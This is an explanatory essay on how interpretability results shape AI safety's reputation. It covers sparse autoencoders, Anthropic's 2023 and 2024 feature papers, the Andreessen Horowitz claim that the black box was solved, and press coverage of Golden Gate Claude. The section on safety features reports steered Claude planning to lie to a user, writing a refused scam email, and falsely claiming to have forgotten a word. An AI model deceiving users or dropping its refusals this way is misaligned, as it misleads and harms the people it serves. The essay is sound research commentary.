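# Interpretability results as the public face of AI safety research

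## What interpretability is and how a result can shape a field's reputation

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The press has covered its results widely since 2023, for example when Anthropic released a version of its chatbot Claude that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Coverage like that gives a field a reputation, which may draw people and money into safety research generally. The same reputation may also lead newcomers and the public to think that safety research is little more than looking inside models. People in the field have firm views on which of these effects has occurred, but there are few measurements.

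### Why visible numbers do not explain a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers (its weights) and a recipe for multiplying and adding them. When a user types a question, the program converts the words into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and uses the result to predict the next word. The people who run the model can print every weight and every intermediate result, whereas neuroscientists can't get such a complete record of a brain. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) writes that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves".

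AI models are hard to interpret because nobody chose what the numbers inside them mean. Engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, but nobody decides that the 4,000th number in the 20th layer will stand for sarcasm. A researcher can see that this number is 2.7 and learn nothing from it. Journalists usually call such a system a black box, although researchers can see all the numbers and only lack their meanings. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an Anthropic leaflet for business customers, compares the problem to an alphabet in which a single letter seldom means anything alone and nobody knows how the letters combine.

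The natural place to look for meaning is the neuron, a single number in a layer's output. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reports that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. If each neuron were instead monosemantic, meaning that it stood for one concept, explaining a model would be long but straightforward work. The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a different combination of neurons, with the combinations overlapping. In one toy model, researchers trained a tiny network to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. This compression can be useful when concepts rarely appear together, because they seldom interfere. In late 2026, researchers still disagreed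 about how common such mixing is in real models.

### Features, sparse autoencoders, steering and probes

A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Bereska and Gavves define it more strictly, as a unit that can't be broken down into simpler independent parts, but they allow for features that match no human concept. They call the notion "central yet elusive".

An invented example shows the idea. Take a layer with three neurons and four features, where one unit of each feature adds the following amounts to the neurons:

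| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fog | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Apologies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| San Francisco | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the model reads a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and the neurons show 7, 5 and 3. The 7 alone doesn't identify the topic, since bridges, apologies and San Francisco all raise the first neuron. But the three numbers equal two units of "bridges" (4, 2, 0) plus three units of "San Francisco" (3, 3, 3). They also equal three units of bridges, one of fog and one of apologies. Both combinations fit exactly, so choosing between them requires another criterion. If that criterion is to use few features, the first is better because it uses two instead of three.

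Nobody starts with the table for a real model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such a table from a huge number of readings. Its training rewards it for rebuilding each reading accurately out of features and for keeping few features active at a time, which is what "sparse" means. The features come out without names, so researchers name them by looking at which texts activate each one most strongly. Anthropic's team used this method to find many millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The preference for few active features is an assumption about how the model organises its knowledge, and a neat list of features doesn't prove the assumption right.

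Steering means turning a feature up or down while the model runs. In the example, raising "bridges" from two units to ten changes the reading from 7, 5, 3 to 23, 13, 3, and the model continues its calculation with the new numbers. The weights don't change, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes this in its definition of steering. If the model then starts talking about bridges, the researchers have evidence that the feature affects the output.

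A probe is a simpler tool. The researcher picks one thing to detect, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. In the example, a probe for bridges might learn to subtract the third neuron's value from the first's and report a bridge whenever the result is above zero. The reading 7, 5, 3 gives 4, so the probe reports a bridge. San Francisco alone gives 0, and fog or apologies alone give a negative number, so it doesn't report one. A probe detects only what the researcher chose to look for, and even a very accurate one shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

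Mechanistic interpretability, the ambitious branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer the steps a model takes, ideally in a form as explicit as a computer program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term. They include the narrowest technical use, which requires a claim about cause and effect, a broader one that covers any study of a model's internals, and one that refers to a cultural movement. The cultural use is relevant to the field's prestige because a movement can gain followers whether or not its methods work.

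### The other safety agendas

Interpretability is one of many lines of safety research. Arb Research, a group that surveys technical safety work every year, sorted about 800 links into dozens of agendas in its 2025 review, after roughly two hours on each entry. Much simplified, and with governance added, the main agendas are these:

- Interpretability studies the inside of a model, either to reverse-engineer it or, in a version that the review calls "pragmatic", to build quick tools from probes and steering.
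- Behavioural testing judges a model by what it does, for instance whether it can help with a biological weapon or complete long tasks alone.
- Alignment training uses feedback and written principles to push a model towards the conduct its makers want.
- Scalable oversight, as a *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* by a postdoctoral researcher describes it, deals with outputs that people cannot easily evaluate directly.
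- Control research assumes that a model may be working against its operators and looks for ways to get useful work from it anyway.
- Reasoning monitoring checks the working that a model writes out before its answer for signs of deception.
- Robustness research builds defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.
- Data filtering and unlearning keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or remove it later.
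- Theoretical work seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.
- Multi-agent research studies what happens when many AI systems deal with one another.
- Governance covers laws, standards, audits and agreements between companies or states.

Press attention is a poor guide to the size of these agendas. Arb Research put the number of people doing alignment training at more than 500, "in some sense", most of them in little-known teams at AI companies. Press attention doesn't track results very well either. Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, wrote in August 2025 that gains in safety so far had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an absurd degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed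 it by changing the training and the standing instructions, without needing to examine the model's internals, as far as the public knows.

### From a paper to an audience

Three audiences matter for a field's reputation: the public, policymakers, and people who might join. Few of them read the papers.

The company announcement often comes first, and its plain language lets reporters cover the result without reading the technical paper. In its leaflet, a late example of such an announcement, Anthropic tells businesses that interpretability may one day give them warnings about deceptive models and an "audit trail" for regulators, but that the research is at an early stage. A press article then brings the result to the public and officials in a few hundred words, which may leave room for only one idea. Policymakers have a further reason to care, because a tool that could really inspect a model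 would change what a law can require.

Possible recruits also meet the field through podcasts and courses, which can cover it at length. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the researcher Neel Nanda discussed his papers in detail, at a time when he was "producing resources to help build the field". Charbel-Raphaël (2023), who taught AI safety, doubted most of the safety arguments for interpretability research in a long critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, but still used the research in his classes because students found it so engaging. The critique also quotes a commenter, Raymond D, who thought interpretability gives people without technical training a story about why safety matters and how researchers can make progress. The commenter wrote that "no other approach to alignment is anywhere near as good for this". Once a course has students' attention, it can go on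 to teach the other agendas, whereas a news story usually ends before covering them.

### Prestige as a reason to do the research

Interpretability researchers at first paid little attention to any of this. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, March 2022) lists 19 arguments that Nanda, then at Anthropic, had heard for how the work might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Most are technical, such as checking a trained model for deception. Two are titled "cultural shift". In the first, machine learning researchers come to expect a better understanding of their models and so learn more about how models fail. In the second, the same expectation makes it obvious how little anyone understands now. Nanda borrows an analogy from Chris Olah, a founder of the field, in which someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger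 bridge.

Nanda's list has no separate entry for recruitment or prestige. The closest is a remark under another heading that real examples of a misaligned model would help to convince sceptics and "maybe get more people to work on it". When a small discussion group rated the arguments for Nanda, the two cultural shifts came 14th and 16th, and help for regulators came 18th. He warned readers not to take the ratings seriously, and said he wrote the whole post in one to three hours. Still, the list is decent evidence of which arguments were circulating, and outreach was at best a minor one.

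A year later, in April 2023, the post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gave movement building as one reason to publish. If interpretability papers appear regularly at machine learning conferences, it argued, people outside the safety community will notice the field and some will take an interest. The post was mostly about the danger that understanding networks better might help companies build more powerful ones. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* took that worry further and argued for keeping some results private. In the comments on the April post, an academic with students at the University of Melbourne agreed with the movement-building argument and wanted to recruit "aggressively". The academic expected colleagues to take up interpretability if they found it interesting or "likely to be high status", and otherwise to go on making models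 more capable. Another commenter called this "drinking from a poisoned well", because researchers who build more capable models would give most prestige to whatever helped them do so, and the field would drift towards pleasing them.

By August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël was calling outreach the best argument for interpretability he had found so far. He meant this partly as a criticism, because he thought interpretability was a "honeypot" for junior researchers, most of whom would then do better to work on something else. He also suspected that some safety research at the large companies served to make the rest of their work look legitimate, which critics call safety-washing. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied "Strong disagree", arguing that nobody can foresee what a scientific breakthrough will make possible. That argument supports the research itself but doesn't resolve the concern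 about junior researchers.

### Spillover and narrowing

These arguments lead to two predictions. The hopeful one, spillover, is that interpretability's prestige will raise the standing, staffing or funding of other safety agendas. The opposite one, narrowing, is that the public or newcomers will come to equate AI safety with interpretability. The two predictions differ on at least four points.

| Where to look | If there is spillover | If there is narrowing |
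|---|---|---|
| Press articles | Journalists mention other safety work beside the result | Journalists treat interpretability as the whole of AI safety |
| Newcomers | Some arrive for interpretability and move to other agendas | They stay, and other teams struggle to hire |
| Funding | Other agendas grow after interpretability's successes | Interpretability grows at their expense |
| Policy | Officials ask for several kinds of evidence | Officials accept a look inside the model as enough |

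Both effects could occur together. If interpretability brought 100 people into safety research and 20 of them ended up in governance, governance would have gained 20 people even if its share of the field fell, so totals and shares need to be counted separately. Press coverage may also have had very little effect. Interest in all kinds of AI rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some people choose interpretability for reasons unrelated to its fame. Charbel-Raphaël recalled that he was motivated by having a background in mathematics and machine learning and wondering how to reuse it. The best evidence would come from asking newcomers what first drew them in and what they would otherwise have done.

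AI safety's reputation may also affect interpretability's. Potts wanted more of his "smartest colleagues" to take up interpretability, and one of his four suggestions for attracting them was that the field should "diversify away from AI safety". If he is right about those colleagues, the link with safety deters some researchers from joining the field, and interpretability has less prestige to pass on to safety than either prediction assumes.

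### Five questions about a publicised result

Press coverage is the easiest of these places to examine, and five questions get most of what it has to offer:

1. What did the researchers show?
2. Who covered it, and how fast?
3. What did the coverage tell readers about safety?
4. Did it report the limits of the result?
5. Did it mention any other safety work?

The last question bears most directly on narrowing, and the fourth on whether the field earned its reputation. Anthropic's leaflet covers limits fairly well but other work badly. It opens by calling the lack of understanding "a fundamental problem for AI safety" and describes no other approach to the problem. Because the leaflet is the company's own account, it isn't evidence of how the press covers the research.

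A handful of articles is not a representative sample. The stories that are easy to find tend to come from large English-language outlets and to concern results that became famous, so they leave out papers that no journalist wrote about. They also lack a comparison, because an article about a behavioural test may mention interpretability just as little. A few articles can show that journalists made a particular claim, but estimating how often they made it would take a systematic sample of coverage across all the safety agendas.

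## The 2023 features paper and the claim that the black box had been solved

On 4 October 2023, Anthropic published a paper about a very small language model. About a month later, a venture capital firm told the US president that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. People in AI safety still disagree about whether the paper's publicity contributed to the firm's claim.

### Splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 features

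In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model built as a transformer, the standard design. They describe it as in some sense the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". They analyzed a part of the model with 512 neurons, many of which respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

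The team had earlier hoped to build a model whose neurons didn't mix concepts, but gave up. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron turns on for only one context, the model gets that one right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, on the usual logarithmic scale, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces error, so it produces the mixed neuron.

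The researchers therefore left the model as it was and trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion readings from it. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096, or eight per neuron. Of those 4,096 features, 168 were never active on any of 100 million examples and 292 were active on fewer than one in a million, leaving 3,636 to study.

The researchers chose the number of features, 4,096, so it isn't a count of the concepts in the model. With 512 features, the autoencoder found one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, it found three, one active mostly on letters and another on digits. The team couldn't explain the third until they noticed that its strings decoded into readable text, a distinction they hadn't thought to look for.

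One of the best-documented features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active, and 98% of the text on which it is strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. When they gave the model the numbers from one to ten and forced the feature to its highest value, the model's continuation changed to fit the feature's label. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues admit that they picked this feature, and those for DNA, base64 and Hebrew, because they were easy to analyse.

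### What the ratings showed and what remained unproven

To find out whether typical features were as clear, the team had Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, score 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the texts that activated a feature and its effect on the output. Jermyn judged weak activity as well as strong, because many mixed neurons look clean if one checks only their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

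A single rater with a stake in the result is weak evidence, but an automated test supported the same conclusion. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a language model then used the explanation to judge which words the feature made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So the features were easier to explain than neurons, though the explanations left a good deal out.

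Bricken and colleagues were least sure how much of the model they had explained. Replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer would have. The features therefore recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, a figure the team said to take with "a significant grain of salt". They had no systematic way to recognise a good feature and were to some extent "wandering in the dark". They also took no position on whether features are real parts of a model or just a convenient description of it.

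The autoencoder's size was another problem. For a layer of 10,000 neurons with 100 features per neuron, it would need a million features. Each would take about 10,000 numbers to detect and another 10,000 to write back, or 20 billion in all. Training such an autoencoder might cost more than training the model under study. Even if it worked, the team expected "at least one other fundamental barrier", since researchers would still have to turn a vast number of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

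Neel Nanda tried the method on another one-layer model, and the team printed his comments with the paper. He wrote that the core results seemed to hold up, but that more than half of his features were very rarely active and almost identical to each other, and that he couldn't interpret them. Cunningham and colleagues had worked in parallel with the same method and released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) a few weeks before the Anthropic paper, in which Bricken and colleagues credit their work.

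### The announcement and the podcast

Anthropic's page for *Towards Monosemanticity* is dated 5 October 2023. In a longer announcement for general readers, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the company wrote that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". It hoped eventually to make models safer by monitoring and steering them from the inside. It also said that it had succeeded only on a small model and that the next challenge was to do the same with models many times larger and more complicated.

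That is a fair account of the biggest limitation, but it leaves out the smaller ones. The announcement mentions a "blinded human evaluator" but doesn't say that he was one of the paper's authors. It also omits the 79% figure and the difficulty of recognising a good feature, which is as much a scientific problem as an engineering one. It calls interpretability one of Anthropic's "longest-term research bets on AI safety" and describes no other safety work.

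The black box metaphor reached a much larger audience that autumn through Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast. According to the show notes, titled *Peering Into A.I.'s Black Box*, the episode covers three ways that researchers are "unlocking that black box" to make AI more transparent. The notes don't name the three, or any AI company, so it's unclear from them how much of the episode concerned Anthropic's paper. They don't mention safety either. Their example of what can go wrong is a legal brief "riddled with lies", a reliability problem far removed from the catastrophes that motivate many interpretability researchers. The hosts may have said more on air.

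The same episode went on to discuss a "techno-optimist manifesto" by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The blogger Scott Alexander wrote an explainer called "God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity", which appears in Scene Wiki's *Anthropic*, an index to his blog.

### How the claim reached two governments

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, according to *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available*, a consultation notice from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The following week the Press Herald reported that a growing group of investors, software executives and open-source advocates was pushing back because they feared AI laws would protect the largest companies from competition.

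Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden was part of this reaction. The firm had sent it by 3 November, when the software engineer McNamara (2023) described it in the post *Open Source AI* as a warning against restrictions on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The signatories included Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, their partner Martin Casado, Yann LeCun (who led AI research at Meta), the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

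The letter noted that advocates of safety guidelines often refer to the "black box" nature of AI models, and then declared the problem solved. Casado made the same claim to a US Senate forum in December, and the firm also made it in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models.

| Submission | Date | In whose name | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Biden | By 3 November 2023 | Andreessen, Horowitz, Casado, LeCun, Carmack, Cowen and others | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" |
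| Written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum | 6 December 2023 | Casado | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" |
| Written evidence to the House of Lords | Between November 2023 and early 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | The same as in the letter |

The date of the Lords evidence is the hardest to establish. The inquiry's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, but the firm's submission came after the letter to Biden. Somebody uploaded a copy, Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, on 8 January. Much of it matches Casado's Senate statement almost word for word, with Britain replacing America in a passage about competition with China. The firm seems to have reused the black-box claim in the same way, as stock text adapted for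 each government.

Casado (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people can search each line for flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". That reasoning works for ordinary code, which programmers can read, but not for a language model's weights, which nobody can read in that way. His argument could cover language models only if the black-box problem had been solved, as he claimed later in the same paragraph.

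He was using good news about interpretability as a reason to do without governance, a separate safety agenda. His conclusion wouldn't have followed even if the news had been true. A model that researchers understood perfectly could still help somebody carry out an attack, and a reliable way to inspect models would make it easier for a law to require inspections. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of advanced AI, makes the related point that being able to read what is happening inside an AI doesn't automatically let anyone change it to their liking.

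### Who was to blame

Researchers rejected the claim once they noticed it. Nanda, who ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Alexander wrote in his links post for February 2024, preserved in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, that no AI researcher would support it, "despite some recent promising first steps". Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, which collected these reactions and is critical of the firm, there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

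In May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, put part of the blame on Anthropic. In a review of the company's next big interpretability paper, he wrote that the way Anthropic presents such work has consequences, and that it seemed to have led to a policy memo dismissing safety advocates on the grounds that interpretability was solved. His criticism was part of a broader accusation of safety-washing. One commenter took him to mean Andreessen Horowitz's claim and called the criticism unfair, since Anthropic's team had been clear that the problem was far from solved. Another thought Andreessen Horowitz was lying to governments and hadn't been misled by hype.

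Casper accepted that these points were basically fair. But he still wanted to know where the public and officials get the idea that interpretability has been solved, and he suspected that Anthropic's broad claims contributed. As an example, he cited the statement that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models". That statement comes from the May 2024 paper, so it can't have influenced the letter, which was written in November 2023.

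The case against Anthropic therefore has to rest on what the company published in October 2023. The timing fits, since the letter followed within about a month. An investor might also hear the line about "engineering rather than science" as "solved in principle", because investors routinely fund engineering. But neither the letter nor Casado's statement identifies the advances, and nobody has produced a draft or an email connecting them to Anthropic's paper. Anyone who read the company's announcement to the end would have learned that the method had worked only on a small model.

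The firm's argument for open-source models also depended on the claim, so it had a reason to make it regardless of what Anthropic published. Carmack says he signed without checking the text, so hype about a research paper is a poor explanation for his signature. The error was mainly Andreessen Horowitz's. Anthropic's publicity may have made the claim easier to believe, but that is a guess.

Another commenter on Casper's review took a position in between, saying that outsiders had systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work and that the team could do more to prevent it. That seems right regardless of who misled whom in 2023, because a company can describe the limits of its work accurately and still know from experience that readers will remember only the good news.

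### Whether the claim changed any decision

No law or official decision is known to be based on the claim. Biden's order can't have been, because he signed it before the letter appeared, and most of what officials wrote afterwards suggests they didn't rely on the claim.

Senator Chuck Schumer, who convened the forum to which Casado sent his statement, saw promise in open-source AI. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that competition in the open-source community could help to advance safety and security controls, "but only if" the leading developers changed how they worked. He also warned of immediate and long-term risks if AI went unchecked. In the Senate's Roadmap for AI Policy, published in May 2024, senators still referred to black boxes. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, that such systems may raise questions about whether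 companies are obeying existing laws.

British politicians weren't persuaded either. The Lords inquiry's report, House of Lords (2024), has sections on testing high-risk models and on accredited standards and auditing, the kinds of safeguard that solving the black box was supposed to make less necessary. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), a public summary of the report, mentions the worry that people are building machines beyond "our understanding and control". Later that year, a House of Commons committee's report, *Governance of AI*, called the black box "perhaps the most far-reaching" of the challenges AI poses.

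The claim could still have had less visible effects, such as reassuring an official who never wrote about it or weakening a proposal before anyone published it. Even a clear shift in favour of open-source models would be hard to trace to one sentence, because the firm kept making other arguments too. In February 2024 Horowitz told Axios, in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He meant that they served the biggest companies, an objection that does not depend on interpretability research.

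## Golden Gate Claude, May 2024

The 2023 paper left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people use. On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial products, and in the same week it let the public talk to a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. On the day the study came out, Stephen Casper publicly wondered whether the whole line of work was safety-washing.

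### Three dictionaries for one model

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recorded this total only at the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The total also contains fewer numbers than a layer of neurons, so training an autoencoder on it takes less compute.

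Training minimised the sum of two quantities:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Wᵢ‖

Here x is the reading and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the first part measures the reconstruction error. In the second part, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that one unit of the feature adds to the reconstruction. The constant λ, which the team set to 5, determines how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

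In the three-neuron example from the first section, the reading 7, 5, 3 had two exact explanations, so the first part of the sum is zero for both. For two units of "bridges" and three of "San Francisco", the second part (before multiplying by λ) is 2√5 + 3√3, or about 9.7. For three units of "bridges", one of "fog" and one of "apologies", it is 5√5, or about 11.2. Training therefore favours the first explanation. Because training penalises total activity rather than the number of features, the autoencoder systematically underestimates how active its features are. The team believed this significantly harmed the results.

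The team trained three sets of features, which it called dictionaries. Many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

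Some of the press reported that Anthropic had found 10 million features. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* attributed the number to a company blog post, but Anthropic wrote only of "millions" in its announcement. The nearest figure in the paper is the roughly 12 million working features in the largest dictionary, which could reasonably be rounded to 10 million. Like the 4,096 features of 2023, the 12 million aren't a count of the model's concepts, and nobody checked that all of them made sense.

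Features were again more specific in larger dictionaries. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones, and they estimated that a concept which occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

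The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variation in the readings unexplained.

### What the features responded to

The bridge feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist sights. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. To check four such features, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 examples of each for how well the text matched the label. Where the feature was strongly active, the text matched the label very well.

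That test shows that the bridge is usually present when the feature is active. It was much harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, and the team offered only a basic check. This matters a great deal for safety because a deception detector is of little use if it misses most deceptions.

The team had picked those four features because they were easy to interpret. A fairer comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons found that the features were clearly easier to explain on average. The features also weren't just copies of individual neurons, since 82% of those in a random sample had a correlation of 0.3 or less with their best-matching neuron.

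One of the more impressive features responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a variable misspelt "rihgt" and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

The features that most affected an answer weren't always the most active. In one test, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues switched features off one at a time to see which affected the answer, "Sacramento". The five most important included features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California, which ranked only 70th and 97th by activity. The researchers admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked.

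### The safety features and the warning attached to them

Some features matched things that safety researchers worry about, such as backdoors in code, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and the desire for power. Turning them up changed what Claude did. With the scam email feature high enough, it wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write. With the secrecy feature at five times its usual maximum, it planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

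In the most encouraging experiment, the researchers told Claude to forget a word. A model of this kind can't do that on request, but Claude claimed that it had. When the researchers turned up a feature for inner conflict, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

Templeton and colleagues repeatedly told readers not to infer much from these features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things, and a model that has read countless stories about traitors and killer robots is bound to have features for them. The label "treacherous turns" sounds more alarming than some of the text that activates the feature. It is safety researchers' term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, but the texts that activated the feature most include a complaint about online platforms that introduce adverts once they dominate a market. The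 team wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many might be.

### One feature, turned up for 24 hours

Anthropic chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature for its public demonstration. Visitors to its website could click a small bridge logo to talk to a version of Claude with that one feature turned up.

According to the paper, the researchers split each reading of the model's activations into the part the autoencoder could reconstruct and the remainder. At every token, including those in the user's message, they set the bridge feature to a fixed high value in the reconstruction, added the remainder back unchanged and let the model continue. In the paper's example, they set the feature to ten times the highest value they had seen, and Claude said it was the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, a steered model typically produced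 nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

The replies fell between normal conversation and nonsense. According to Anthropic, a person who asked how to spend $10 would be told to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll. A request for a love story produced one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". In *Golden Gate Claude*, he called the demo "absurdly fun and weird".

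Golden Gate Claude reached people the paper didn't because it required less background. Readers of the paper need to know what a dictionary of features is to understand the bridge feature, but visitors to the website only needed to know what a normal answer looks like. The subject was also harmless. A Claude that wrote scams or racist abuse would have illustrated the same mechanism, but Anthropic could hardly have put it online.

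Users couldn't tell from chatting with the model how Anthropic had changed it. A hidden instruction to pretend to be a bridge might have produced much the same replies. Anthropic therefore had to explain that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity, without using an instruction or extra training. The change was precise in that it involved one feature, but it made the bridge come up in answers about unrelated subjects. Casper later called the demo impressive but wished Anthropic had tried to show it could make a model unlearn something.

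The bridge remained the standard illustration long after the demo ended. A study group used it on an event page, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, to introduce a session on the technical papers. In 2025, TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* explained features by retelling the story. Anthropic also used it in the leaflet for business customers, which suggested that the demo might point to a future in which users have a "much stronger ability to steer AI models", and that such methods could improve on prompt engineering, or writing better instructions.

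### How the press covered it

Anthropic had prepared material for the three audiences that matter to a field's reputation. It had a plain-language announcement for the public and a policy memo for officials. For possible recruits, Templeton and colleagues ended their paper with a notice that their team of 18 was "growing fast" and that recruiting was a top priority.

The New York Times ran an article on the day of the release, as did the trade site VentureBeat, with *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Axios published *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) three days later. WIRED interviewed the team, and Gizmodo mentioned that interview in its own report. The podcast Hard Fork hosted Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, ten days after the release. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) suspected that Anthropic had "orchestrated" the New York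 Times article. Anthropic probably did give the newspaper advance notice, but companies and scientific journals do that routinely, and it doesn't show that the reporting was uncritical.

Journalists described the basic result fairly accurately, though some overstated it. The paper doesn't support Data Privacy and Security Insider's headline, *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), because nobody had audited anything. VentureBeat contrasted the millions of features found with "billions" in the largest models, but the researchers had said they had no estimate of the total.

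Most outlets were cautiously hopeful about safety. Axios wrote that AI programs might become easier to understand and control and "with luck, less dangerous", but that the same dials could make a model more harmful in the wrong hands. GZERO Media repeated a comparison with medicine that Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, had made to the New York Times. He expected understanding models to help people see when something was about to go wrong.

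The press gave the limits of the research more space than one might expect. Axios reported that the method was expensive, had covered only a fraction of the model and might have to be started again for each new model. VentureBeat called the research very early and limited in scope. Even Casper credited the New York Times with helpful critical commentary on the limitations. In that article Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, said there were many challenges ahead but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". GZERO Media ran only a few paragraphs and mentioned no limits.

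Other safety work was mostly missing from the coverage. Axios and GZERO Media described none. VentureBeat briefly mentioned Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, as something that interpretability might improve. Hard Fork was the exception. Its episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (The New York Times, 2024) had a separate segment on AI safety, about OpenAI withdrawing early access to a voice assistant for safety reasons. The show notes also recommended an article by former OpenAI board members who argued that AI companies mustn't govern themselves. Listeners probably didn't conclude from this that safety consists of interpretability. But they may not have connected the two at all, in which case the "major breakthrough" in the show notes would have done little for the reputation of safety research.

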